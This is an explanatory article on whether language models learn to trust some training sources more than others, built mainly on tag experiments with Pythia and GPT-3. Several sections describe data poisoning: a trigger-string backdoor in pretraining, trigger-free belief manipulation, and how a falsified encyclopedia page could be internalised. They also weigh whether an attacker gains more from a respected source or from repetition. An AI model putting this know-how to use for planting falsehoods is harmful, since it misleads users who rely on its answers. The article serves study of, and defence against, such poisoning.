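# How language models may learn which sources to trust, and what that means when the information is false

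## What does it mean for a language model to absorb a claim?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, and the models learn many facts about the world, such as capital cities and baking temperatures, along with some errors. Since about 2023, researchers have been asking whether models absorb some documents more readily than others because the source looks reliable, and whether someone who wanted a model to give false answers could exploit that.

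### How training changes a model

A language model predicts tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, a model completes it more or less at random. After training on a large volume of text, it tends to predict "right", "around" or "back".

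The model itself consists of weights, which are numbers (often billions of them), and code that uses those numbers to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. Training starts by measuring how badly the model predicted a document. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the usual measure, called the loss, is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for all the weights together. Suppose the document contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and the model gives "Rome" a probability of one in a hundred at that point. The token then adds about 4.6 to the loss. At a probability of one half it would add only 0.7. The training program next computes the gradient, which records for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

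θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. In practice, each step averages over a batch of documents, and modern optimisers adjust the formula, but the idea is the same.

The update makes the sentence easier to predict without checking whether the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The same weights also help to predict other sentences about Paris, Rome and famous towers, so making "Rome" more likely here may also change the model's answers elsewhere, by a little or a lot.

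Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts text from a mostly unchecked collection of up to trillions of tokens. Finetuning continues training on a smaller set of material chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions helpfully or refusing dangerous requests. Developers often call everything after pretraining "post-training". Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often check their finetuning data by hand, while pretraining data is too large for anyone to verify in full. A stranger's web page is therefore far more likely to get into the pretraining data than the finetuning data.

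### Learned in training or read in the prompt

A claim can also reach a model without training. A user can paste it into the prompt, or the system around the model can fetch it, as when a chatbot searches the web before replying. Fetching documents for a model to read while it answers is called retrieval. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the model no longer has access to the claim after the conversation ends, unless someone supplies it again or the developer later trains on the conversation.

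*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes an attacker's control over training data from control over the documents or web pages that a model takes in at run time. One person might have both kinds of control through the same page, since a crawler may collect it for training this year and a search tool may fetch it next year. But the two routes have different effects and need different repairs.

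If a chatbot retrieves a false page from a website, the site's owner can correct the page, and the chatbot will get the corrected text the next time it fetches it. The company running the chatbot can also stop using the site, or a user can supply a better source. Correcting the page does not change a model that has already trained on the old version. Someone has to change the model's weights, which normally only the developer can do. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with a copy can change them, but each copy has to be fixed separately.

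Correcting a claim that a model has absorbed is also difficult. Retraining is expensive. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) notes that attempts to edit single facts in the weights can unintentionally affect other knowledge and erase rarer facts. Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data. Exact unlearning requires retraining from the start or from a saved checkpoint, while approximate methods are less expensive but offer weaker guarantees.

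Arve Hjalmar Holmen, an ordinary Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT about himself and got back a story in which he had murdered two of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a complaint announcement from the European privacy group noyb. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. This was a hallucination, meaning that the model made the story up; nobody had planted it. The story stopped appearing once ChatGPT began searching the web for information about people. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version since improved with online search (Euronews, 2025). noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, and that Holmen could not be sure it was gone unless the model was fully retrained. Both can be right, because search changes the text the model receives but not its weights. *When AI hallucinates facts about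 individuals* (Meyerdierks and Jansen, October 2026) reported that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint.

A third place to intervene is the output. noyb reports that in an earlier dispute over a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data but could block it on certain prompts. People can now ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate personal information out of ChatGPT's responses, according to the company's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Regulators have pressed for more. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that Canada's privacy commissioners faulted the company because users had no way to access, correct or delete such data.

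Search can't always correct what a model learned in training, because models sometimes ignore a document that conflicts with it. Augenstein describes experiments in which altered documents easily swayed models on facts that never change, but swayed them less on facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint, which is roughly the opposite of what one would want. With documents retrieved from the real web, however, her group found that models resisted outright less often than artificial tests had suggested.

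Models also handle the two kinds of claim differently in conversation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model false facts in two ways. They either put the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions, or used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on many machine-written documents that all treat the fact as true. Both methods got the model to use the false fact in related tasks. But when they told the model to scrutinise its views, or had a second model argue against it, the prompted model often dropped the claim, while the finetuned model usually kept it unless the claim was blatantly absurd.

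Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when an ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, which gives the user something to check. Their finetuned models presented the fact as their own knowledge. They also trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing the fact, and then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. So finetuning can teach a model to treat a certain part of its prompt almost as it treats its own knowledge. Even then, the claims held up less well under challenge than claims trained directly into the weights.

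### Internalising, and what "belief" means here

A language model has absorbed a claim from a training document if it treats the claim as true when it later answers related questions, rather than only being able to recite it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) calls this "internalising" and gives the example of a model trained on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". If the model has internalised the sentence, it suggests travelling to Rome when asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower. A model that still sends the visitor to Paris may have learned little more than the string of words.

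A model can internalise a claim to different degrees. If it was trained on the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it might say "Rome" when asked directly where the tower is, but still recommend a hotel in Paris to someone who wants to stay nearby. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of internalisation, so they measure it with particular sets of questions. A different set could lead to a different conclusion about the same model.

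Researchers often go further and say that the model "believes" the claim. Philosophers dispute this. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that models have internal states that represent the world, but points out that this would not be enough for belief, since imagining also represents things. Someone who believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is mistaken, whereas someone who only imagines it there is not. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four practical tests for calling something inside a model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and whether the model uses it to produce its answers.

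Experimenters mostly use "believes" in a limited sense. Sutradhar and Roger use it to mean that the model "behaves as if it does". Slocum and colleagues also test whether an implanted claim withstands challenge and examine the activity inside the model, but they too are measuring how closely the claim resembles ordinary knowledge. This limited sense is enough for questions about false information, because a traveller wrongly sent to Rome is in the wrong city whether or not the model has beliefs in a philosophical sense. "Trust" is also defined by behaviour. A model "trusts" one source more than another if training on it changes the model's later answers more.

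### When the trusted page is wrong

Suppose a model's training data includes an encyclopedia page that defines an unknown word, "bgn", as another name for Charles Darwin, and an anonymous forum post that defines a second unknown word, "qwe", as another name for Marie Curie. A human reader would trust the encyclopedia more. A model might come to do something similar without instruction, because during training the contents of encyclopedia pages have helped it predict other text more than the contents of forum posts have. If so, after training once on each document, the model would be more likely to treat bgn as Darwin when answering questions than to treat qwe as Curie. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this kind of change implicit meta-learning, where ordinary training alters how much the model learns from later documents.

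That sounds like a good habit on the whole, but it causes trouble if somebody edits the encyclopedia page to say that bgn means Napoleon. The page still has the same layout, tone and web address as the site's other pages, and the model has only those features to go on. Krasheninnikov, in a 2024 summary of the same paper, stresses that a text need only *seem* useful for the model to internalise it better. The model would then internalise the false claim better because similar pages had been accurate.

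Wikipedia makes the example less far-fetched, since anyone can edit it and, as Zhang and colleagues note, developers often give it extra weight in training. This extra weight is different from selective trust. It means that the model trains on the page more often or that the page counts for more in the loss, whereas selective trust would mean that the model learns more from the page each time.

Selective trust in training is also easy to confuse with a preference among documents the model reads as it answers. Augenstein reports that models make more use of retrieved documents from fact-checking sites, possibly because such sites write directly and assertively. This isn't evidence that training on fact-checking sites would affect the weights more than training on other sites would.

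### Poisoning, with and without a trigger

Data poisoning is putting chosen material into training data to change what the trained model does. Some researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks on the database from which a system retrieves documents, but those attacks don't change the model's weights.

Much of the research on data poisoning deals with backdoors, where the bad behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In one attack, Zhang and colleagues added invented conversations to the pretraining data in which a user's message contained a special string and the assistant replied with random characters. The resulting models produced gibberish when the string was present, but otherwise their output was indistinguishable from that of unpoisoned models on the researchers' measure. An ordinary quality test would therefore have missed the problem.

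Trigger-free poisoning changes a model's ordinary answers, so anyone who asks an affected question may get a false answer. In a version they call belief manipulation, Zhang and colleagues trained models on conversations in which the assistant always gave the wrong answer to certain factual comparisons. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one poisoned model replied that it was slightly smaller and gave an area for Texas that was less than half the real one. The falsified definition of bgn is another example, because a user could encounter it just by asking what the word means, without typing a secret string.

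How much a falsified encyclopedia page should worry anyone, compared with the same falsehood on a forum, depends on three questions.

An attacker gains by choosing a respected source only if models learn more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this selective trust in small experiments that used random tags to represent sources.

It is unclear whether the effect is strong in real training, since the same researchers concede that they used only toy datasets. On the real web, a claim's source is one of several influences, including how often the claim appears and how plausible it is. If repetition matters much more than the source's reputation, an attacker would gain more from a thousand forum posts than from one encyclopedia page.

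A developer can only repair an error it knows about, and both backdoors and trigger-free falsehoods are hard to find. A backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. An ordinary question can reveal a trigger-free falsehood, but the falsehood sits among millions of other facts, so a tester has to think of asking what bgn means and already know the right answer.

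## Can a model learn which sources to trust without being told?

The main evidence that a model can learn which sources to trust without being told comes from *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023). The researchers trained a language model on short statements about people with made-up names. Each statement began with one of two random strings, one used only for true statements and the other only for false ones. When the model then trained on statements about new people, it made more use of those that began with the string previously used for true statements, although nothing in the new training data rewarded it for doing so.

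A workshop paper from the same year, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, had already described the effect. The 2024 paper added more tests and renamed the effect implicit meta-learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues dropped the older name, "meta-out-of-context learning", because many people found it confusing, but it still appears in the literature.

### Famous people under random names

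The experiment needed statements whose truth the researchers could set themselves, so they hid real people behind invented names. They began with a database of 2.23 million notable people and kept the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers. Each person got a random five-character alias. (The paper shortens these to three letters in its examples, such as "xyz" and "bgn".)

The dataset has six questions about each person, covering gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. An exact birthday such as 20 July 356 BC would identify abc as Alexander the Great almost as surely as a definition would. To avoid this, the researchers replaced dates before 1900 with centuries and dates from 1900 to 1999 with decades, though they aren't sure the precaution was necessary.

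A definition links an alias to a person and consists of a source tag, the alias and the person's name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags are random six-character strings, so the model can learn what they mean only from the finetuning data. A real word such as "define" would already have a meaning from pretraining. The reliable tag always appears with definitions that agree with the answers in the dataset, and the unreliable tag always appears with definitions that disagree.

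Definitions and questions are separate training documents, so the definition is never in the model's context when it answers a question. The model can use only what training on the definition stored in its weights. In the 2023 version, Krasheninnikov and colleagues divided the 4,000 people as follows.

| When the people appear | Tag on the definition | Does the definition agree with the answers? | Are there questions in training? | Share of people |
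|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Reliable | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Stage 1 | Unreliable | No | Yes | 25% |
| Stage 1 | No definition | – | Yes | 10% |
| Stage 1, under their real names | No definition | – | Yes | 10% |
| Stage 2 | Reliable | Yes | No | 10% |
| Stage 2 | Unreliable | Yes | No | 10% |
| Testing only | No definition | – | No | 10% |

### Stage 1: the tags acquire a record

The main experiments used the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia, an open research model. In stage 1, the model trains on a mix of definitions and questions, going through the whole set 20 times.

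Suppose that "qwerty" is the reliable tag and "asdfgh" the unreliable one. One document reads "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", and others give answers about xyz, such as that she was born in the 1st century BC and lived in Egypt. Another document reads "asdfgh abc Socrates", but the answers about abc are that he lived in the United Kingdom and died in the 19th century.

The researchers held back one of the six questions about each person and used it as a test. If that question is what xyz did, the definition helps, because a model that connects xyz with Cleopatra can answer "queen" from what it already knows about her. The definition of abc would mislead the model on the same question, because it points to Socrates, a Greek philosopher, while the other answers about abc describe a British king.

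The model answered questions about people with a reliable definition better than questions about people with no definition, as one would expect. It did slightly worse on people with a misleading definition than on people with none. So some of the false definitions affected the model's answers, even though their tag had never marked anything true and the training questions contradicted them. The researchers found this a little surprising, since using those definitions could only make the training questions harder to answer.

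The main evidence of what the model learned is the difference in accuracy between groups, because raw accuracy includes correct guesses. Pythia scored well above zero even on aliases it had never seen, since some questions, such as those about gender, are easy to guess.

### Stage 2: new people, no questions

Stage 2 continues training the same model, with ten passes over definitions of people who did not appear in stage 1. The data contains no questions and might include definitions such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "asdfgh qwe Curie".

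The researchers now treat both definitions as correct, so the right test answers about bgn are those that fit Darwin, and the right answers about qwe are those that fit Curie. The researchers assigned the tags to people at random, so the tag is the only systematic difference between the two groups. If the model does better on questions about bgn than about qwe, it must be because of something it learned about the tags in stage 1.

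The model did do better. In the paper's illustration, it answers that bgn was a scientist but that qwe was a king. The data includes so many royals that "king" is a reasonable guess for a model that hasn't used the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times, each time with new aliases, new tags and the people divided differently, so a quirk of one string can't explain the result. They describe the effect as small but significant.

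The gap was much larger on a second test, entity attribution, which asks the model who the alias refers to. The researchers worded this question four ways, asking for the person's name, what the alias means, what it stands for and who it is. None of these questions appeared in training, so the definitions affected more than the type of question the model had practised.

On entity attribution for the stage 1 people with false definitions, Pythia sometimes named the person in the false definition but never the person whom the training answers described. For example, after training on one false definition naming Socrates and five accurate answers about a British king, it could say "Socrates" but did not name the king.

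### Why this counts as meta-learning

The loss in stage 1 has two parts:

L₁ = L(definitions) + L(questions)

A model that internalises "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" can predict the answers about xyz more easily, which lowers its loss on questions. Stage 1 therefore rewards the model for using reliable definitions, and it would be strange if training did not teach it to do so.

Stage 2 has no questions, so its loss is only

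L₂ = L(definitions)

The model can lower this loss by assigning a higher probability to "Darwin" after "qwerty bgn" and to "Curie" after "asdfgh qwe". L₂ does not depend on whether the model later answers questions about bgn as though they were about Darwin. The training losses for definitions with the two tags were essentially identical within each stage. The model had learned to recite both kinds equally well, but it used one kind more when answering questions.

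Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Researchers often produce it deliberately, by training a model to learn quickly from later examples. The effect here is called "implicit" because nobody designed the training to produce it. Stage 1 left the weights at a point where a small training update on a definition with the reliable tag changed the answers to related questions more than a similar update on a definition with the unreliable tag.

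One possible explanation is that the model learned that "qwerty" means "is" and "asdfgh" means "is not". It would then have read the second definition in stage 2 as "qwe is not Curie" and so not treated qwe as Curie. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation useful, but doubt that anyone could have predicted the result from it, because neither stage's loss required the model to apply these meanings to people it had not been trained to answer questions about.

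In another test, they skipped stage 1 and trained a model only on new definitions, with the real words "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model was better at naming the people whose definitions used "is", but no better at answering questions about attributes such as their country. Ordinary negation therefore reproduced only part of the effect.

The researchers also placed each definition directly before the question about it, to separate the effect from what happens when a model reads a source in its prompt. Pythia learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable tag, even for people it had never trained on. But this requires no change in how the model learns, because the definition is in the prompt each time.

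### When the reliable source is sometimes wrong

Real sources are rarely right or wrong every time, so the researchers varied how well the tags matched the truth, using a number α between 0.5 and 1. At α = 1 the match is perfect, as in the main experiment. At α = 0.5, half the definitions under each tag are true, so the tag carries no information about whether a definition is true.

When the tags were uninformative, the model ignored them and internalised definitions only according to whether they agreed with the answers in training. As α rose, the difference between the tags grew. At α = 0.95, where one in 20 definitions with the reliable tag was false, a model asked to name the person was more likely to follow a false definition with the reliable tag than a true one with the unreliable tag.

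This is the closest the experiment comes to the falsified encyclopedia page. The false definitions benefited from the accuracy of the other 95%, even though the training data included answers that contradicted them. For a planted claim about an obscure subject, the training data might contain no contradicting answers. The naming test favours definitions, however, because the training answers give dates, places and occupations but never a name.

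A further test makes the result harder to interpret. In the 2024 version, the researchers added definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen in stage 1. On entity attribution, the model did better with this unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one.

The result looks more like a penalty for the unreliable tag than a bonus for the reliable one, at least on this test. If the model had simply learned to give extra weight to sources with a good record, an unknown source should have come somewhere between the reliable and unreliable ones. If so, an attacker would have good reason to avoid a source with a bad record, but might gain no advantage from imitating a respected source rather than setting up a new one. However, a new string may simply stand out more in training, which would have little to do with trust.

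### Where the effect weakens or disappears

The standard word order in a definition is tag, alias, name, as in "qwerty bgn Darwin". The researchers tried all six orders, and on entity attribution they found the effect only when the person's name came last. "bgn qwerty Darwin" also worked, but "qwerty Darwin bgn" did not.

This fits a known weakness of language models called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". In an example from *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), a model finetuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" doesn't predict his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Similarly, a model that learns to produce "bgn" after "Darwin" has not learned to produce "Darwin" after "bgn".

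On ordinary questions, the order alias, name, tag produced a weaker effect, but one still very unlikely to be chance (p = 4.8 × 10⁻⁸). The order name, alias, tag also seemed to produce an effect, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect a different cause. In that case, scores fell during stage 2 for people tagged as unreliable and for aliases the model had never seen. Word order may matter less in real web pages than in a dataset with one fixed sentence pattern, because a web page usually states its main claims several times in different ways.

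The effect was unclear in small models and became visible at about 1 billion weights. It also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Larger models may show the effect partly because they know more. A model can only use "bgn is Darwin" to answer questions correctly if it already knows when Darwin lived and what he did, and the researchers note that only larger models may know some of these facts. The trend therefore doesn't show that models become steadily more selective about sources as they grow. All the models tested are also small compared with the commercial systems of 2026.

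The researchers also built a dataset of about 6,900 films, books and other creative works, with four questions on each. Pythia showed the effect again, though the gap on ordinary questions was smaller. Among the GPT-Neo models, only the largest showed it on this harder dataset.

The evidence from T5 is weaker than the main text of the 2024 paper suggests. T5 has a different architecture, with separate parts for reading an input and writing an output, so the researchers had to split each definition in two. For example, "qwerty xyz" was the input and "Cleopatra" was the output. In single-stage training, something like the effect appeared, but accuracy was falling at the same time, and the researchers acknowledge in the appendix that it isn't clear what was happening. In two-stage training, the stage 2 difference appeared with the famous people but not with the creative works.

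Larger training batches also weakened the effect. It practically vanished at about 16,000 documents per batch, where each update used essentially the entire dataset. But with larger batches the model also did worse on every group of questions, so it may simply have learned less. With a smaller Pythia model, the trend showed signs of reversing at the smallest batch size, 32.

The effect was about as strong when Pythia trained on all the data together instead of in two separate stages. This setup is a little closer to pretraining, in which a model trains on a source's old and new claims mixed together. But the result is harder to interpret, because the model is still learning what the tags mean while it learns about the new people.

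### Numbers and handwritten digits

All the experiments above used models already trained on a great deal of human writing, which might have taught them something about trustworthy and untrustworthy statements. To test whether that training was necessary, the researchers trained a very small model from scratch on an artificial language of aliases, numbers and the words "yes" and "no".

Each alias stood for a whole number from 0 to 99, so a definition might give xyz as 42. Each question was whether the alias's number appeared in a list of eight. For "xyz 2 31 95 42 8 27 6 74?", the answer is yes. Across 50 runs, the model internalised new definitions with the reliable tag slightly more than those with the unreliable tag. The difference was statistically very clear, so a model can acquire this kind of selectivity without having read any human text about honesty or authority.

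In the same test, the effect depended on the number of training questions, which was 12 for each alias. When the researchers gave the model more, its accuracy on new questions easily reached 99%, but definitions stopped making any difference in either stage, presumably because the model could work out each number from the questions alone. A tag seems to gain influence only if the statements it marks contain information that the model can't easily learn elsewhere. Models might therefore learn little about the reliability of a web source that only repeats what thousands of other pages contain.

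The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on pictures of handwritten digits arranged in a three-by-three grid, with each arrangement serving as an alias. A definition showed the grid and gave the network the correct label for all nine positions. Its tag was a pattern of black and white squares along the top of the grid. A question highlighted one digit, and the network had to give its label.

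With at least 50 grids to learn, the network did much better on questions about new grids whose definitions had carried the reliable pattern, and this advantage increased with the number of grids. The network had no language, so the cause of the effect must be fairly general. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues admit that the set-up is somewhat contrived, and it gives little evidence of how strong the effect would be among real documents.

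### Two invented news outlets

Berglund and colleagues tested source reliability in a much larger model, the original GPT-3 with 175 billion weights. Their paper is mainly about whether models can use facts from training that the prompt doesn't mention, and it cites the earlier workshop paper on tags.

The experiment used 60 invented chatbots and two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. The outlets gave different accounts of what each chatbot does. TechNews might report that a chatbot answers in German, while BusinessNews reports that it does something else. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no outlet attached, each matching one of the two accounts. TechNews's reliability was the share of these unattributed descriptions that matched its account.

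The remaining 20 chatbots had only the two conflicting reports. After training, the researchers asked the model what each of these chatbots does and checked whether its answer matched TechNews. They trained the model five times at each level of reliability. The model's answers matched TechNews for 98% of these chatbots when TechNews was always right, 100% when it was right 90% of the time, and 92% when it was right 75% of the time. When neither outlet was more reliable, the figure was 60%, not far from an even split.

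Even when TechNews was right about only 75% of the chatbots with known answers, the model repeated its claims about nearly every new one. If models treat real sources this way, then when two sources disagree, they will usually repeat the more accurate one, even if it is not especially accurate.

These figures are more impressive than the small gap on ordinary questions in the tag experiment, but GPT-3's task was easier. GPT-3 had to choose between two conflicting statements, whereas Pythia was trained on only one definition of each new person. GPT-3 also had plenty of practice at this choice, because the descriptions in its training data that named no source usually repeated TechNews. It could have learned this pattern and applied it at test time. In that case, it may have learned BusinessNews's reports just as thoroughly but not repeated them when the prompt named no outlet.

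The test also measured only whether the model could recall a description. Recall is easier than acting on a claim, as the same paper shows in experiments without competing sources. After training on 300 copies of a single description of each chatbot, GPT-3 behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Replacing the copies with 300 different paraphrases raised the figure to 17%. Berglund and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of experiment by requiring the model to behave as the more reliable outlet described, but the early results were inconclusive.

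### What later work adds

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes both experiments as a form of abduction, which means inferring the explanation that best accounts for what one has observed. Here, the observations would be the answers that agree with a certain source, and the explanation would be that the source is reliable. This description doesn't settle whether a model represents "this source is reliable" anywhere inside it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for traces of the tags in the model's activations and found none with the standard word order.

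*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models judge sources, points out that models often don't see several documents at once during training, let alone several on the same subject. A model therefore has to build up a source's record from documents scattered across many updates. The tag experiments show that this is possible with two sources, each with a consistent record over hundreds of short statements. It is unclear whether the results would carry over to larger systems trained on the web, which has millions of sources, many of which appear only a few times.

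Some developers have tried labeling training documents with their web domain or another source identifier. *The SMeL Test* calls the resulting models "small proofs of concept that lack modern post-training", but expects more capable models trained this way to judge sources better.

Repeating the tag experiment would be inexpensive, since one run of the main version takes about six hours on a single high-end graphics processor. A version with newer models, many more tags and some tags that appear only rarely would test the result under less favourable conditions. It would not settle why the effect occurs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their lack of a conclusive explanation as their first limitation, ahead of their use of toy data. They found some evidence that training aligns the updates from reliable definitions with those from related questions, but could not establish what causes this.

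## How could ordinary training produce this selective trust?

Nobody has established why a model would learn more from one source than from another, but researchers have proposed several explanations. In some, the source affects the training update, so a claim from a distrusted source has little effect on the model's other answers. In others, the model stores claims from every source but draws on some more than others when it answers. If the second kind of explanation is right, a planted falsehood that the model rarely uses could still resurface under a different prompt.

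### When learning a definition helps with a question

Suppose a model trains on the definition "qwerty bgn Darwin", and a tester later asks what bgn did. Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on the definition, and g_Q the gradient of the loss on the question with its correct answer, "scientist". Training on the definition moves the weights by −ηg_D. If the step is small, the loss on the question changes by about

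ΔL_Q ≈ −η (g_D · g_Q) = −η ‖g_D‖ ‖g_Q‖ cos φ

The dot product g_D · g_Q multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. It is positive when changes to the weights that make the definition easier to predict also tend to make the answer easier to predict. It depends on the length of each gradient, ‖g‖, and the cosine of the angle φ between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

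Suppose the step size is 0.01, the definition gradient has length 2 and the question gradient has length 3. If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.10 for a definition with the trusted tag, the loss on the question changes by −0.01 × 2 × 3 × 0.10 = −0.006. If the cosine is 0.04 for a definition with the other tag, the loss changes by −0.0024. Both changes are tiny, but the trusted definition lowers the loss 2.5 times as much, and the difference can build up over many updates.

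The loss on the definition itself falls by about η‖g_D‖², or 0.04, in both cases. A model can therefore learn to reproduce two definitions equally well while learning to use one of them more, as happened in the tag experiment.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this difference in Pythia after stage 1, before the model had trained on any definitions of the new people. They compared the gradient of each person's definition, across all the model's weights, with the gradients of the questions about that person. On average, both the cosine and the dot product were higher for definitions with the reliable tag, so stage 1 had already changed what an update would do. But by the formula above, a larger dot product just means that a small step on the definition helps more with the question, so the measurement describes the effect more precisely but doesn't explain why stage 1 produced it.

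### A side effect of small batches

One possible cause is that training programs update the weights after each small batch of documents instead of after the whole dataset. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out how this changes the result. Suppose a program shuffles N documents, splits them into batches of B and takes one step per batch. If the steps are small, then on average one pass through the data has almost the same result as smoothly minimising a modified loss:

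L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖² + [(N − B)/(N − 1)] (η/4B) Γ(θ)

Γ(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖²

Here L is the average loss over the documents, Lᵢ is the loss on document i, and Γ is the variance of the documents' gradients. Training therefore slightly favours weights at which different documents have similar gradients, although the loss the developer chose does not include Γ.

The squared distance between two gradients is ‖g_D‖² + ‖g_Q‖² − 2(g_D · g_Q). In the example above, that comes to 11.8 for the trusted tag and 12.52 for the other. So if the lengths stay the same, reducing the variance means increasing the dot products. (Training can also reduce the variance by making the gradients shorter.)

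Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the two tags differ in how alignment affects the model's answers. If training aligns "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" with the questions about xyz, the model answers those questions better. If it aligns "asdfgh abc Socrates" with the questions about abc, the penalty falls, but the answers shift towards Socrates and get worse. Stage 1 would then leave the model with more alignment for the reliable tag, so new definitions with that tag would influence its answers more.

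Some methods designed for meta-learning also increase these dot products. MAML tries an update on one batch from a task, measures the loss on another batch from the same task, and adjusts the starting weights so that the trial update would have worked better. Reptile trains on one task for several steps and then moves the starting weights partway towards the result. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) showed that, for small steps, both methods amount to ordinary training plus a term that increases the dot product between gradients from different batches of the same task. Relative to the ordinary training part, this term is four times as large in MAML as in Reptile.

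In Reptile, the push comes simply from taking steps one after another. The first step moves the weights, so the program measures the second gradient at a slightly different point. For two steps of size α, the gradients add up to

g₁ + g₂ ≈ ḡ₁ + ḡ₂ − αH₂ḡ₁

where the bars mark gradients at the starting weights and H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of the second batch's loss. Averaged over random batches, H₂ḡ₁ is half the gradient of ḡ₁ · ḡ₂, so subtracting it from the quantity that training moves against makes the dot product larger. Ordinary training also takes steps in sequence, which makes it less surprising that it could produce meta-learning by accident. However, MAML and Reptile work on one task at a time, whereas ordinary training mixes everything together and does nothing to pair a definition with its own questions.

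### Testing the small-batch explanation

The penalty on gradient variance is proportional to η/B, and it disappears when a batch contains the whole dataset, because N − B is then zero. This fits the earlier finding that selective trust in Pythia weakened as batches grew. But Pythia also learned less overall with large batches, and a model that has learned few definitions of either kind can't show much difference between them.

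A better test would keep the batches large and add the variance penalty to the loss explicitly. Smith and colleagues did something similar with an image classifier trained at an eighth of the best learning rate. It did significantly better on test images with the penalty, and the best penalty strength equalled the best learning rate, as their theory suggests. If an explicit penalty restored selective trust in large-batch training, it would be much harder to blame poorer learning.

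There is also a problem with the gradient measurements. The penalty concerns squared distances between gradients, and for the new people, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the distances were either similar for the two tags or larger for the reliable one. They think this is because definitions with the reliable tag had longer gradients. For the stage 1 people, the distances were smaller for the reliable tag, but the unreliable definitions contradicted the answers, so one would expect their gradients to agree less anyway.

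The theory may not apply closely to these models. It assumes that Nη/B is small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation", and it covers plain gradient descent, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues mostly used Adafactor, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that gradient alignment is probably part of the mechanism, but that it's unclear whether small batches cause the alignment.

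### Reading from where trusted statements are stored

Another hypothesis is selective retrieval, where "retrieval" means recalling information from the weights, not fetching documents. In stage 1, the model might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways because the tags are different strings. It would learn to draw on the definitions with the reliable tag, since those help it answer the training questions. In stage 2, the model would store new definitions with that tag in a similar way, and would draw on them too.

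Selective retrieval is compatible with gradient alignment, because gradient alignment is about how training could produce selective trust, while selective retrieval is about how the finished model might carry it out. In the simplest version of selective retrieval, a model asked about xyz would detect that the definition of xyz had the reliable tag, and would therefore use that definition.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested that version with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. They gave the stage 1 model questions about the aliases and trained probes to predict whether each alias had a definition and, if so, which tag it carried. They then tested the probes on aliases not used to train them, so memorising the training aliases wouldn't help.

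The probes failed at both tasks with the standard order of tag, alias, name, but succeeded with the order alias, tag, name. This fits the reversal curse described earlier. In "xyz qwerty Cleopatra", the model has to predict the tag after seeing the alias, so the alias later cues the tag. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", the tag comes first, so the model never has to predict it from the alias.

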